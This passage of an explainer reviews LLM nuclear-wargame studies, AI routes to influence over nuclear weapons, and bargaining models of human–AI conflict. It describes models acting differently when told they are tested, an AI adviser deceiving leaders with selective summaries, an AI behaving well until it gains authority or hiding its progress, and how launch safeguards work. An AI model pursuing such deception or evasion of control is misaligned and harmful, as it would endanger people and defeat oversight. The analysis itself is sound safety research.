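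The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% to 23% of their escalation answers, with two Chinese models, ERNIE and GLM, at the low and high ends. Nearly all of these choices were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2% of every model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Jensen and colleagues considered this consistent with the nuclear taboo, which is almost the opposite of Payne's conclusion. They were more concerned about the threats, because officials who repeatedly see a model recommend nuclear threats might come to regard them as normal.

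The models' answers also varied between runs. The models gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% of the questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked DeepSeek-V3.2 the same question could easily have received opposite advice about a nuclear threat, since 78% of its nuclear answers came from questions that it answered differently in another run. The researchers introduced some of this variation deliberately by shuffling the options and using a setting that allows random variation. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

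The models' answers depended more on which state they advised than on the wording. In otherwise identical situations, the models on average chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Telling them that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a possible nuclear strike increased the rate by at most eight percentage points.

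The answers may differ between states because the states' real policies differ. Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a quarter of the answers written for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But the differences could still affect how one state sees another. An analyst who used such a model to predict North Korea's next move would start out thinking nuclear threats were likely, whether or not the crisis justified it.

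A model's behaviour in a crisis was a poor predictor of its answers to other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, yet it refused to cooperate with arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Every model almost always advised states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them.

### A defenceless opponent

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes a scenario in which the only reasons not to launch were moral. Two fictional countries competed for a resource, and only one had nuclear weapons, so the other could not retaliate. After nine rounds of rising pressure, the nuclear-armed country had armed its weapons. The model advised that country in the tenth and last round by choosing a number from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (launch). Its instructions stated that the leadership "expects you to WIN"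 and never mentioned civilians or ethics.

Touchent tested nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, and ran each combination of model, language and situation 30 times. The language had a large effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Situation of the armed country | Launches in English | Launches in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Losing, and could win only by launching | 97% | 90% |
| Level with its opponent | 93% | 17% |
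| Certain to win without launching | 40% | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate fell similarly when the strike was unnecessary, from 53% in English to 13% in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. GPT-5.2, for example, destroyed an already defeated opponent in 100% of its English runs and 97% of its Japanese runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched every time in French and Portuguese, so using a language other than English did not always make a model more cautious.

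To find out why Japanese mattered, Touchent told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. When the prompt was in English and the strike was unnecessary, the launch rate was 93% if the model reasoned in English and 37% if it reasoned in Japanese. Changing only the prompt's language had a much smaller effect. Before Touchent added the instruction about reasoning, the rate in English had been 40%, so an apparently neutral sentence more than doubled it.

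The reasoning in Japanese often mentioned moral costs and millions of lives, though the prompt did not. Even in English, when the strike was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral language and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. This doesn't show that the moral language caused the restraint, because the model produced its reasoning and its decision together. Touchent suggests that Japanese text carries more associations with the suffering of atomic bomb survivors, which is plausible, although no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki.

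### Why the rates differ so much

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 nuclear studies, which makes it possible to compare their designs without changing the model.

| | Jensen and colleagues | Payne | Touchent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Adviser to a real state | Leader of a fictional state | Adviser to a fictional state in a board game |
| Task | Recommend a course of action | Come out ahead in a contest for territory | Win |
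| Options | Five, of which two were nuclear | 30, from surrender to all-out nuclear war | A scale from 0 to 10, with launch at the top |
| Retaliation | Left to the model's judgement | Possible | Impossible |
| Length | One decision | Up to 40 turns | One decision after nine fixed rounds |
| GPT-5.2 and nuclear use | Under 2% of answers | Reached that level in 64% of games | Launched in 93–100% of runs |

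Part of the gap between the first two studies arises because a game counts as nuclear if a model reaches the threshold even once. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about a third of 20-turn games. Payne counted 28 actions at or above the level of tactical nuclear use, out of about 650 choices in the tournament, but this excludes actions on the final turn of a game. Even if both sides had ended every game with such an action, the share would be about 11%. So the models stayed below nuclear use in the great majority of their decisions, as they did in the benchmark. Longer games also let each side respond to the other's escalation, which a single question doesn't.

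The instruction to win may matter even more. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own small wargame about a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries. Both are analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons. Their AI players set their own goals and described their moves in their own words. The players avoided war both before and after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts then gave that side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, nuclear strikes followed.

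League and Dawson infer that escalation may come from a game's objectives rather than the models' character. But they ran each version only a few times, and they say they don't know the cause. Their game, unlike Payne's, also let players write their own moves, and they could not tell how much that contributed.

The list of options can shift a model's answers in either direction. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice, and the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. In the original version, the models could only cooperate or refuse, so some of their refusals probably hid a more moderate position. On the escalation questions, they rejected the listed options only 19% of the time.

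Role and framing also affect the results. In Payne's tournament, the briefing described one leader as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk. Gemini's remarks about using its unpredictability as a weapon partly repeat that description, so they are not clear evidence of a reckless personality. Claude wrote that it could not "afford to appear weak" after its briefing had warned against appearing weak. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. This framing removed a safeguard that a real user might encounter.

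The analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie offer a different explanation, that the models' training text contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about how leaders have calmed a crisis. League and Dawson present their result as an alternative, but both explanations could be right. When a strike was unnecessary in Touchent's English test, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched and GPT-5.2 always did, so differences between models can be as large as differences between studies. League and Dawson propose a simple next step, running one model a few hundred times in one scenario and changing the goal and the format of the moves separately.

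### Reducing escalation by changing the instructions

Wording can also make a model less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter repeated the peaceful version of the 2024 experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model that had received little safety training. They scored each country's actions from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for a nuclear attack. With the original instructions, the average score was 6.37.

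The researchers first lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Reducing it from 1 to nearly 0 cut the average score by 48%. In separate runs at the original temperature, they added fewer than 50 words to the instructions. Asking the model to think about balancing its goals against the risk of an unwanted response reduced the score by 28%. Asking it to think about ways to de-escalate reduced the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. Adding a short summary of research on escalation reduced it by only 8%.

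Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that escalation in such games is easy to change, but they tested only one small model, with ten runs for each setting. Lowering the temperature also mainly makes a model stick to its most likely answer. That helps when nuclear strikes are rare outliers, as they were in this game, but it would not help with a model such as GPT-5.2 in Touchent's test, whose most likely answer was to launch.

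The fix also depends on whoever writes the instructions. A staff officer under pressure to produce options for victory may leave out the sentence about de-escalation or add one that works against it. Less escalation also isn't always better. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 lost every match against another model because its opponents learned from its restraint that they could advance safely. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the simulated countries that escalated less achieved their goals.

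### Would people have done better?

A model's rate of nuclear use is hard to interpret without knowing what people would do in the same game. Payne's tournament had no human players. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers to their scenarios, and they recommend collecting some from experts. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is not a fair comparison, because real leaders have faced few severe nuclear crises and had real cities to lose. League and Dawson also note that wargames push human players towards action too.

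Experts playing by Payne's rules might therefore have used nuclear weapons as well. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative US think tank, held a tabletop exercise and then continued it with language model simulations. It concluded that a regional nuclear strike would not automatically lead to all-out war. The simulations add little independent support, because the organisers trained the model on data from the exercise.

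*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison of models with people, though it did not involve nuclear weapons. Six models received the same briefings and options as groups of graduate students who had taken part in four crisis simulations. Three simulations covered international disputes over the Middle East, Taiwan and the Arctic, and the fourth covered a wildfire. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students in 25–54% of cases. In the second round of the three international simulations, agreement fell to 16–33%.

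Each decision had three to six options, so picking at random would have produced agreement of about 17–33%. By the second round, the models matched the students' choices little better than chance, if at all. This low agreement doesn't show that the models made worse decisions, since nobody knows which choices were right or how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions as the simulations went on. The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, and showed little of the ruthless reasoning that Payne's players produced. Both studies used models from the GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini families, so the difference is more evidence that the set-up shapes the behaviour.

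### From simulated crises to real ones

Models may behave differently in tests than in actual use. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models to play a leader considering a full-scale war against another country, and to rate their willingness to start it from 0 to 100. Some of the models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, were newer than those in the nuclear studies. Half of the prompts began with an extra sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. That sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and ratings fell for all 20 models.

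The sentence also changed which factors influenced the ratings most. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 with it. This happened mainly because the models gave less weight to the chance of success and to public support for the war, not because they consistently gave more weight to civilian casualties. A military that tested a model under an obvious safety label could therefore be misled about both the model's advice and the considerations behind it.

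The bias could also be in the other direction, because a model that recognises a wargame as fiction may choose a dramatic move that it would avoid if it believed lives were at stake. But developers can't count on realism to make a model more careful. In the UK AI Security Institute's replays, Claude Mythos 5 continued its attack after learning that the victim was a real person.

Models may also repeat history instead of reasoning about the situation they face. League and Dawson found that in a set of Napoleonic wargames, an AI-led France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Running such a game a thousand times would show precisely how often the model invades, but not whether invading is wise. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* is more optimistic and suggests that AI could help leaders explore where escalation tends to get out of control. That would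 require models to resemble real decision-makers, and *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which used models as players in a repeated conflict game, cautions that such experiments cannot replace historical analysis, experiments with people or surveys of experts.

Payne writes that "no one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT", but he is concerned that similar systems will advise people making strategic decisions. Games played only by machines can't measure whether people would follow that advice. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* argues for wargames in which real people make hard decisions with AI support. The aircraft experiment with West Point cadets measured something similar for a simple task, in which participants learned from practice rounds with feedback when they were right. Officers who receive a model's advice in a nuclear crisis will have had no such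 practice in a real one.

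## How could an AI agent gain influence over nuclear weapons?

A real AI agent would have to acquire the influence over nuclear weapons that researchers gave each model at the start of the simulated crises. A government could give the agent authority, or leaders could rely on its advice. The agent could also break into networks, deceive or persuade people in the chain of command, or ally with a state or faction that already has weapons. RAND, a US research institute, examined three of these routes in a 2025 study of whether AI could cause human extinction. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists them as deliberate integration into nuclear decisions, deception, and unauthorised control.

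An AI agent could gain influence over nuclear weapons with or without launch authority, which is the power to issue an order that crews and weapons will accept as valid.

| Route | Does the AI need launch authority? | Who decides to fire? |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Yes, and the government supplies it | The AI |
| Advice | No | A leader who relies on the AI's account of events |
| Intrusion | Only to send a launch order, not to falsify a warning | The AI if it sends the order, a leader if it falsifies the warning |
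| Deception or persuasion | Not to mislead a leader, but a launch crew would expect a valid order | The person it has misled |
| Alliance | No, if the partner has it | The partner |

A leader who believes false information about an attack can still give a valid launch order, and the codes, locks and crews will then work as designed. Keeping AI away from the launch order therefore blocks only some of its routes to influence. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* similarly argues that preventing a "Skynet" scenario, in which an AI takes over nuclear weapons as in the *Terminator* films, does little to reduce the risk of unintended launches.

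### Locks, codes and crews

US nuclear weapons have several layers of protection against unauthorised use. Many have a permissive action link, a lock that keeps anyone from arming or firing the weapon without the right code. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety* (2020), commanders may depart from a particular safety rule in an emergency, but may never use a nuclear weapon before an authentic order arrives.

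Inside the warhead, switches called stronglinks keep electricity away from the parts that start the detonation. As the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* explains, one stronglink lets electricity through only when it receives a specific pattern of pulses that represents human intent. A person has to enter this pattern, because the weapon cannot store it, and a wrong pattern locks the switch. A second stronglink typically lets electricity through only when sensors show that the warhead is following its expected flight path.

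The Pentagon also uses background investigations, medical checks and interviews to screen everyone who works with the weapons, and re-evaluates them periodically. Under the two-person rule, nobody may have access to a weapon alone. Both people must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a missile launch centre, the two key slots are too far apart for one person to reach both.

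The design standard for US warheads allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a premature nuclear detonation over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. For each accident or other abnormal event, such as a lightning strike, the limit is one in a million. These figures are of little use for judging the danger from an AI agent, because an agent could deliberately search for the right signal, unlike a fault or accident. Protection against a deliberate attempt depends on keeping the codes secret and on people refusing to act without them. Other nuclear states publish much less about their safeguards, so theirs may be weaker.

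### Authority from a government

Delegation is the only route on which a government would remove the barriers itself. The government would have to connect the AI to the launch system and redesign any step that now requires a person, such as entering the intent signal. The Soviet Perimeter system shows that a government can automate much of this process.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government will want to let an AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons, because political leaders do not give up the most important decision of their lives, and authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power. The article also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is weak evidence, since a military would probably keep such a project secret.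 The argument about leaders is stronger, but it applies mainly while they are alive and able to decide. The Soviet Perimeter system was meant for when leaders were dead or unable to decide, and a leader could approve a similar system without giving up any power in the meantime.

US law is a further obstacle. In a 2024 policy statement quoted in *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), Congress said that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. A later Congress could change this policy.

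Governments would be more tempted to delegate authority to a more capable AI. One technical objection today is that an enemy could manipulate the data an AI receives, but this would carry less weight if the system were very hard to deceive. Governments might also extend the AI's authority gradually, for example from missile defence to conventional strikes, as it built up a good record. But that record could not fully establish that the system was safe, because an AI that wanted launch authority for its own purposes would have every reason to behave well until it received that authority.

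### Influence as an adviser

An AI adviser would need access to the information leaders receive, and enough of their trust to affect what they believe. It might not need an official role in nuclear command. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points out that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems, and that a very large number of other networks and sensors feed into them or could. Leaders may not know that AI in one of these other systems has shaped what they see.

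An AI adviser with its own aims could mislead a president without lying, by choosing which reports to include in a summary. Suppose 200 intelligence reports arrive during a crisis, and ten of them suggest that the enemy is preparing to attack. The AI could include those ten and leave out most of the others. Every sentence in the summary could be accurate, so an official who checked each one against its source would find nothing wrong. To detect the problem, someone would have to read the reports that the AI had left out, but people use such software mainly to avoid that reading.

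Independent sources of information are the best protection. The United States checks missile warnings with two kinds of sensor, and a president also hears from generals, diplomats and intelligence agencies. Hays notes that during the Cold War one command assessed warnings and another carried out launch orders, which reduced the risk of an automatic response. These checks weaken if every agency uses the same model to prepare its advice.

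AI Frontiers replies that leaders would not follow an AI's advice against their own judgement. That is probably true, but an AI adviser can influence that judgement. A president who has read a week of alarming AI-written summaries may decide to strike without feeling that the decision came from software. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) therefore says it is unclear what meaningful human control would mean if leaders relied on such assessments.

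Greater capability makes this route easier, because people reasonably trust an adviser that is usually right. A more capable AI could also better predict which facts would sway a particular leader. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would help leaders know which assessments to treat with caution, but they would still need another source to check the AI's account against.

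### Intrusion into networks

RAND expected that an AI seeking unauthorised control would most likely work through computer networks rather than through physical access to weapons. The best recent evidence on whether AI can break into networks comes from a test that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported on 1 December 2026. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help.

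Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the network, Zero Energy, as belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive research. The institute built it with a security firm and did not deliberately include a way to break in. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without login details for the company's systems. Its goal was to recover a scrambled administrator password that would give it control of the research systems. The models had no instructions on how to do this, so they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools.

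| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Several conditions made the task easier. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no human or AI security team responded to intrusions. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal servers that the researchers had meant to be inaccessible at the start. But Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and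 GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the models had no internet access, so they could not look anything up. The institute thinks they can probably do more than the test showed.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but cautioned that it did not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or avoid detection by a capable security team.

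A nuclear command system is a much harder target than the test network. The models began with a connection to the network they were attacking, whereas the old US nuclear network was not connected to the internet. An outside agent would first need a way in, perhaps through a supplier or a person with access. Zero Energy was also a small network of fairly standard office software, while US nuclear command consists of hundreds of parts from different decades, some of them analogue. The biggest difference is that one password was enough to win the test, while a nuclear launch also needs valid codes and people to turn the keys. An agent that controlled every computer on a command network could therefore still be unable to launch a weapon.

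Modernisation will remove some of these differences. Hays expects the change from analogue to digital equipment to make the system faster and more resilient, but also to create new weaknesses in its software and supply chains. An intruder could also choose an easier target than the launch order, such as an intelligence database or a warning display. To be believed, a false warning would still have to match data from other sensors. In 1979, NORAD dismissed a false alarm because other sensors did not confirm it.

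The models also have limits on real systems. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested how well the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest category, "elite".

These limits may not last long. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete on their own was doubling every 4.7 months. Newer models have exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an easier simulated company network, though it succeeded in only three of ten attempts. More skill will help an agent find flaws in software, but it will help much less in getting a code that exists only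 on paper in a safe. A very capable agent might therefore find it easier to influence the people who can open the safe.

### Deception and persuasion

RAND distinguished two forms of deception. "Soft" disinformation is messaging about an adversary or a political situation that convinces leaders a strike is necessary. "Hard" disinformation is false technical data, such as a fake missile track. The hard form usually requires access to a sensor or network, so an agent would have to combine it with intrusion. The soft form may require only a way to reach the leader or the people around them. Shanahan gives the example of fabricated audio or video of senior political or military leaders making statements about a crisis.

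An AI agent would gain most from deceiving the leader who decides whether to use the weapons. The US president can order a launch alone, and the two-person rule applies only to the people who handle the weapons. A launch crew would not act on just a convincing voice, because its orders have to contain the right codes. Without those codes, an agent would have to persuade several screened and trained people to break the rules together, and also find a way past the locks.

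Leaders can check a suspicious message with their own intelligence services or by calling the other government, and they are likely to be very reluctant to start a nuclear war. But checking takes time, and they would have little if the deception arrived minutes before a supposed attack. AI Frontiers considers deception a more realistic danger than an AI with launch authority, and notes that US and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images or spread them online. These cases show that such material reaches the leaders of nuclear states, although sharing a fake image is very different from launching missiles because of one.

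A more capable agent could also make one false story appear to come from several independent sources. Claude Mythos 5 tried a simple version of this in July 2026 when it invented a reviewer, but it failed to convince the maintainer. A more convincing attempt might combine false news reports, forged messages and altered sensor data that all agreed.

Research on AI persuasion is little help in judging whether an AI could get a head of state to order a nuclear strike. UK AISI published large experiments on conversational persuasion in the journal *Science* in December 2025, but changing someone's mind in a conversation is much easier than getting a leader to order a strike.

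### Alliance with a state or faction

An AI that allied itself with a nuclear-armed government would not have to bypass the weapons' security, because the government already has the codes and the crews. The AI would need to offer something valuable, such as intelligence, cyberattacks or new weapons designs, and the government would have to believe that the AI would keep its side of the bargain.

Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* examines related scenarios in which people use advanced AI to wage war or dominate others. Martin rates war as highly severe and moderately plausible, based on intuition rather than measurement. The analysis leaves out AI systems that act against their operators. An alliance between a government and an AI could involve both problems, with the government using the AI to win a war while the AI uses the government to obtain resources or protection.

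The main obstacle for an AI allied with a nuclear-armed government is that the government has its own interests. If the government fires nuclear weapons, the retaliation will fall on its cities, while the AI may have copies running elsewhere. A sensible government would therefore be suspicious if the AI encouraged it to escalate. It could also stop cooperating, so the AI would have influence over the weapons without controlling them.

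Unlike a government, a faction such as a rebellious military unit might capture weapons without getting the codes. Permissive action links are locks designed partly for this situation, and some can also disable the weapon if someone tampers with it. A faction that seized power in a coup might get the codes as well, and the locks would then open for it as they did for the previous government.

A more capable AI would have more to offer, especially to a government that was losing a war and had few other options. But its cyber skills alone may not stay rare enough to give it much influence. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Haigh expects models that anyone can download to match the Zero Energy result during 2027. States could then run such models themselves instead of bargaining with an AI, and more factions would also have access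 to them.

### RAND's four requirements

The RAND team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, set out its conclusions in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. To cause extinction, an AI would need to:

- adopt extinction as a goal
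- control the physical systems that create the threat, such as the means to launch nuclear weapons
- persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- keep operating without people to maintain it

The team concluded that an AI that lacked any one of these four capabilities would fail. Even an AI that could launch every warhead in the world would probably not kill everyone. Still, Vermeer considered it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

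Causing extinction is much harder than causing nuclear weapons to be used, so this result is less reassuring about a single strike or a regional nuclear war. An AI could cause either without wanting extinction or being able to survive on its own. It also might not need both of the other capabilities. If it persuaded a leader that an attack was under way, it might not need access to the weapons itself, because the leader would already control them.

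A large nuclear war would probably destroy many of the power stations and data centres an AI depended on, and kill the people who run and maintain them. An AI that planned ahead would therefore have a strong reason to avoid such a war, though it might still gain from being able to threaten one.

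## How does access to nuclear weapons change the stakes of a conflict with AI?

Most conflicts of interest never become wars, because fighting destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them. This could also be true between people and an AI system whose goals clashed with theirs. Nuclear weapons greatly increase what a war would destroy. That could keep the peace or let the AI dictate terms, depending largely on which side would suffer the losses.

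### The bargaining model of war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) argued that even when both sides expect to gain more than they lose from a war, they would do better to agree on the likely result in advance and avoid the losses of fighting. The common explanation that both sides expect a net gain is therefore incomplete, because a theory of war also has to explain why they sometimes can't reach such an agreement.

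In Fearon's model, sides A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and the winner of a war takes all of it. A would win with probability *p*. War costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. A expects *p* − *a* from fighting, so it rejects any smaller share. B expects 1 − *p* − *b*, so it will let A have up to *p* + *b*. Both sides prefer any division between these limits to war, and political scientists call these divisions the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *b*, so some deal exists whenever fighting is costly.

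The result depends on three assumptions: that there is one true chance of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently; that neither side likes gambling with such stakes; and that the prize can be divided. Fearon also made an exception for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applied the model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason about an opponent's moves and are roughly as powerful as humanity. The model excludes much weaker systems because they would pose little danger, and vastly stronger ones because they would have no need to bargain. It could apply to a weaker system with nuclear weapons, which could do enormous damage without matching humanity in other ways.

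Suppose that people and an AI dispute control of energy and computing power worth 1 in total. The AI would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.2 by fighting. The AI therefore expects 0.4 from war, and people expect 0.2. Both would do at least as well under a peaceful split that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.8. The table, which uses invented numbers, shows how this range changes with the losses from war.

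| Situation | Cost to the AI | Value it puts on harming people | Cost to people | Least the AI accepts | Most people would give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Cheap copies | 0.02 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.8 |
| Cheap copies and spite | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.8 |
| Nuclear losses for people only | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Nuclear losses for both | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

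*AI and the Probability of Conflict*, an essay about rival states that use obedient AI, argues that AI could make war cheaper, partly because software costs almost nothing to copy, while an army takes years to replace. In the essay's example, cheap copies shrink the range of settlements both sides prefer to war from 0.4 to 0.22. Peace is still possible, but a smaller misjudgement could prevent it.

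If the AI also values harming its opponent at 0.3, it demands at least 0.88. People would rather fight than give up more than 0.8, so no deal is acceptable to both sides.

Nuclear weapons could raise people's losses from a war to 0.9. People would then expect 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 from a war, which is worse than giving up the whole prize. A deal would be possible again, but only one that leaves them with 0.12 or less, so the likely result is coercion without a war.

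If the AI would also lose 0.9 in a war, fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.9 + 0.3 = 0 to it. It would then prefer any positive share to war, despite its spite, but this kind of deterrence works only if the opponent has something to lose.

The example keeps the value the AI places on harming people at 0.3 even when the harm becomes much greater. If the AI instead valued harm at 1.5 times people's losses, the last war in the table would be worth 0.6 − 0.9 + 1.35 = 1.05 to it. That is more than the whole prize, so even its own loss of 0.9 would not deter it. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, considers pure spite quite unlikely but notes that milder forms also leave less room for a deal. Training could produce these milder forms by rewarding systems for their scores relative to opponents, because a system can then benefit from a loss if its opponent loses more.

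### Why they might still fight

Even when a range of acceptable deals exists, the two sides may not find one, because they may disagree about who would win. If both costs are 0.2 and neither side is spiteful, no deal is acceptable to both once the AI's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds people's estimate of that chance by more than 0.4. For example, an AI that puts its chance at 0.9 demands at least 0.7, while people who put the AI's chance at 0.4 offer at most 0.6.

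Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common because AI systems can behave unexpectedly in new situations, there are no past wars between AI and people to learn from, and multiple-choice test scores are weak evidence of military strength. Tests have become more realistic since then, but the UK AI Security Institute still did not expect OpenAI's models to break into its hardest simulated network. Goldstein also worries that people may refuse to see an AI as an opponent and treat their own victory as certain.

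If nuclear weapons raised each side's losses from fighting to 0.9, the estimates would have to differ by more than 1.8, which is impossible because probabilities can differ by at most 1. So when both sides have enough to lose, it matters much less who would win. They could still disagree about whether the other side was willing to fight.

Talking may not settle such disagreements, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength and can hurt itself by proving its real strength. Fearon gives the example of Japan before its 1904 war with Russia. Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work. An AI that had secretly gained access to nuclear missiles would have the same problem. To prove its access, it might have to reveal the weakness it had used, which engineers could then repair. Launching a missile would also prove its access, but could start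 the war that the threat was meant to avoid.

AI might eventually be better than people at proving its strength and intentions. Clifton suggests that an AI could let an opponent inspect copies of it, or build a successor whose goal is to keep a treaty. But AI might be able to start a destructive war before these methods are available. The methods could also make matters worse, because an AI could use them to commit itself to carrying out a threat.

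### Shifting power and first strikes

Two sides that agree about their relative strength can still fail to make peace if the balance is about to change. Suppose the AI would win with probability 0.2 today and 0.6 next year, and war would do each side damage worth 0.2 of what is at stake. People expect 0.6 from fighting now. If they wait, the AI could demand up to 0.8 and leave them with 0.2 from then on. The AI would promise them more than 0.6 forever to avoid a war today, but nobody could make it keep the promise. Fearon points out that the declining side in such a case attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect a later attack.

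Goldstein thinks this problem would be unusually severe with AI, whose abilities can improve quickly and in jumps, partly because AI can help improve AI. Gaining access to nuclear weapons would be another such jump. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to prevent a similar shift in power.

Once the AI had the weapons, attacking it would look much worse. If war did 0.9 in damage to people, their expected payoff from fighting would be 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 even while the AI was weak, so they would do better to wait. The temptation to attack is therefore greatest just before the AI gains access. An AI that understood this would have a reason to hide its progress or strike first.

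Some concessions change the balance of power by themselves. If an AI accepts an off switch, it becomes weaker and has to trust people not to use it. Goldstein sees little room for compromise over an off switch or an AI's right to improve itself. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over things that can't be divided are really problems of commitment. Two sides could draw lots, for example, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result. Likewise, people could promise to leave an AI running for ten years, but it would need a reason to believe them.

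A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. Fearon showed that no peace can hold if the first attacker's advantage is greater than the total cost of war. With costs of 0.2 each, this would happen if the AI won 85% of the time after striking first and 35% of the time after people struck first. The gap of 0.5 is greater than the total cost of 0.4, so at least one side always has a reason to break the agreement. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages between states are often this large, and thought they mostly make wars with other causes more likely. The advantage might be large enough in a conflict with an AI that people could switch off with one command.

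### Keeping a war limited

If a war did start, the two sides would have to find limits both could recognise. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies often rely on obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons, without negotiating them. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. A side that holds back alone gets 0, and its opponent gets 0.3. With these values, a side does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

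Such limits are easier when both sides have similar things to protect. One government can spare another's cities and expect the same in return, but an AI may have no cities or civilians. The distinction between nuclear and other weapons may also mean less to it. Goldstein revives a 1955 proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard to publish "price lists" before any war. In Goldstein's version, people would announce which group of computers they would destroy in return for each city the AI destroyed.

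Fearon doubts that two sides that both want restraint would often fail to achieve it, because they could talk. An AI could talk to governments. Szilard's lists would help most if the AI needed to know exactly what it would lose, but they would not restrain an AI that didn't value the computers listed.

### Coercion with nuclear weapons

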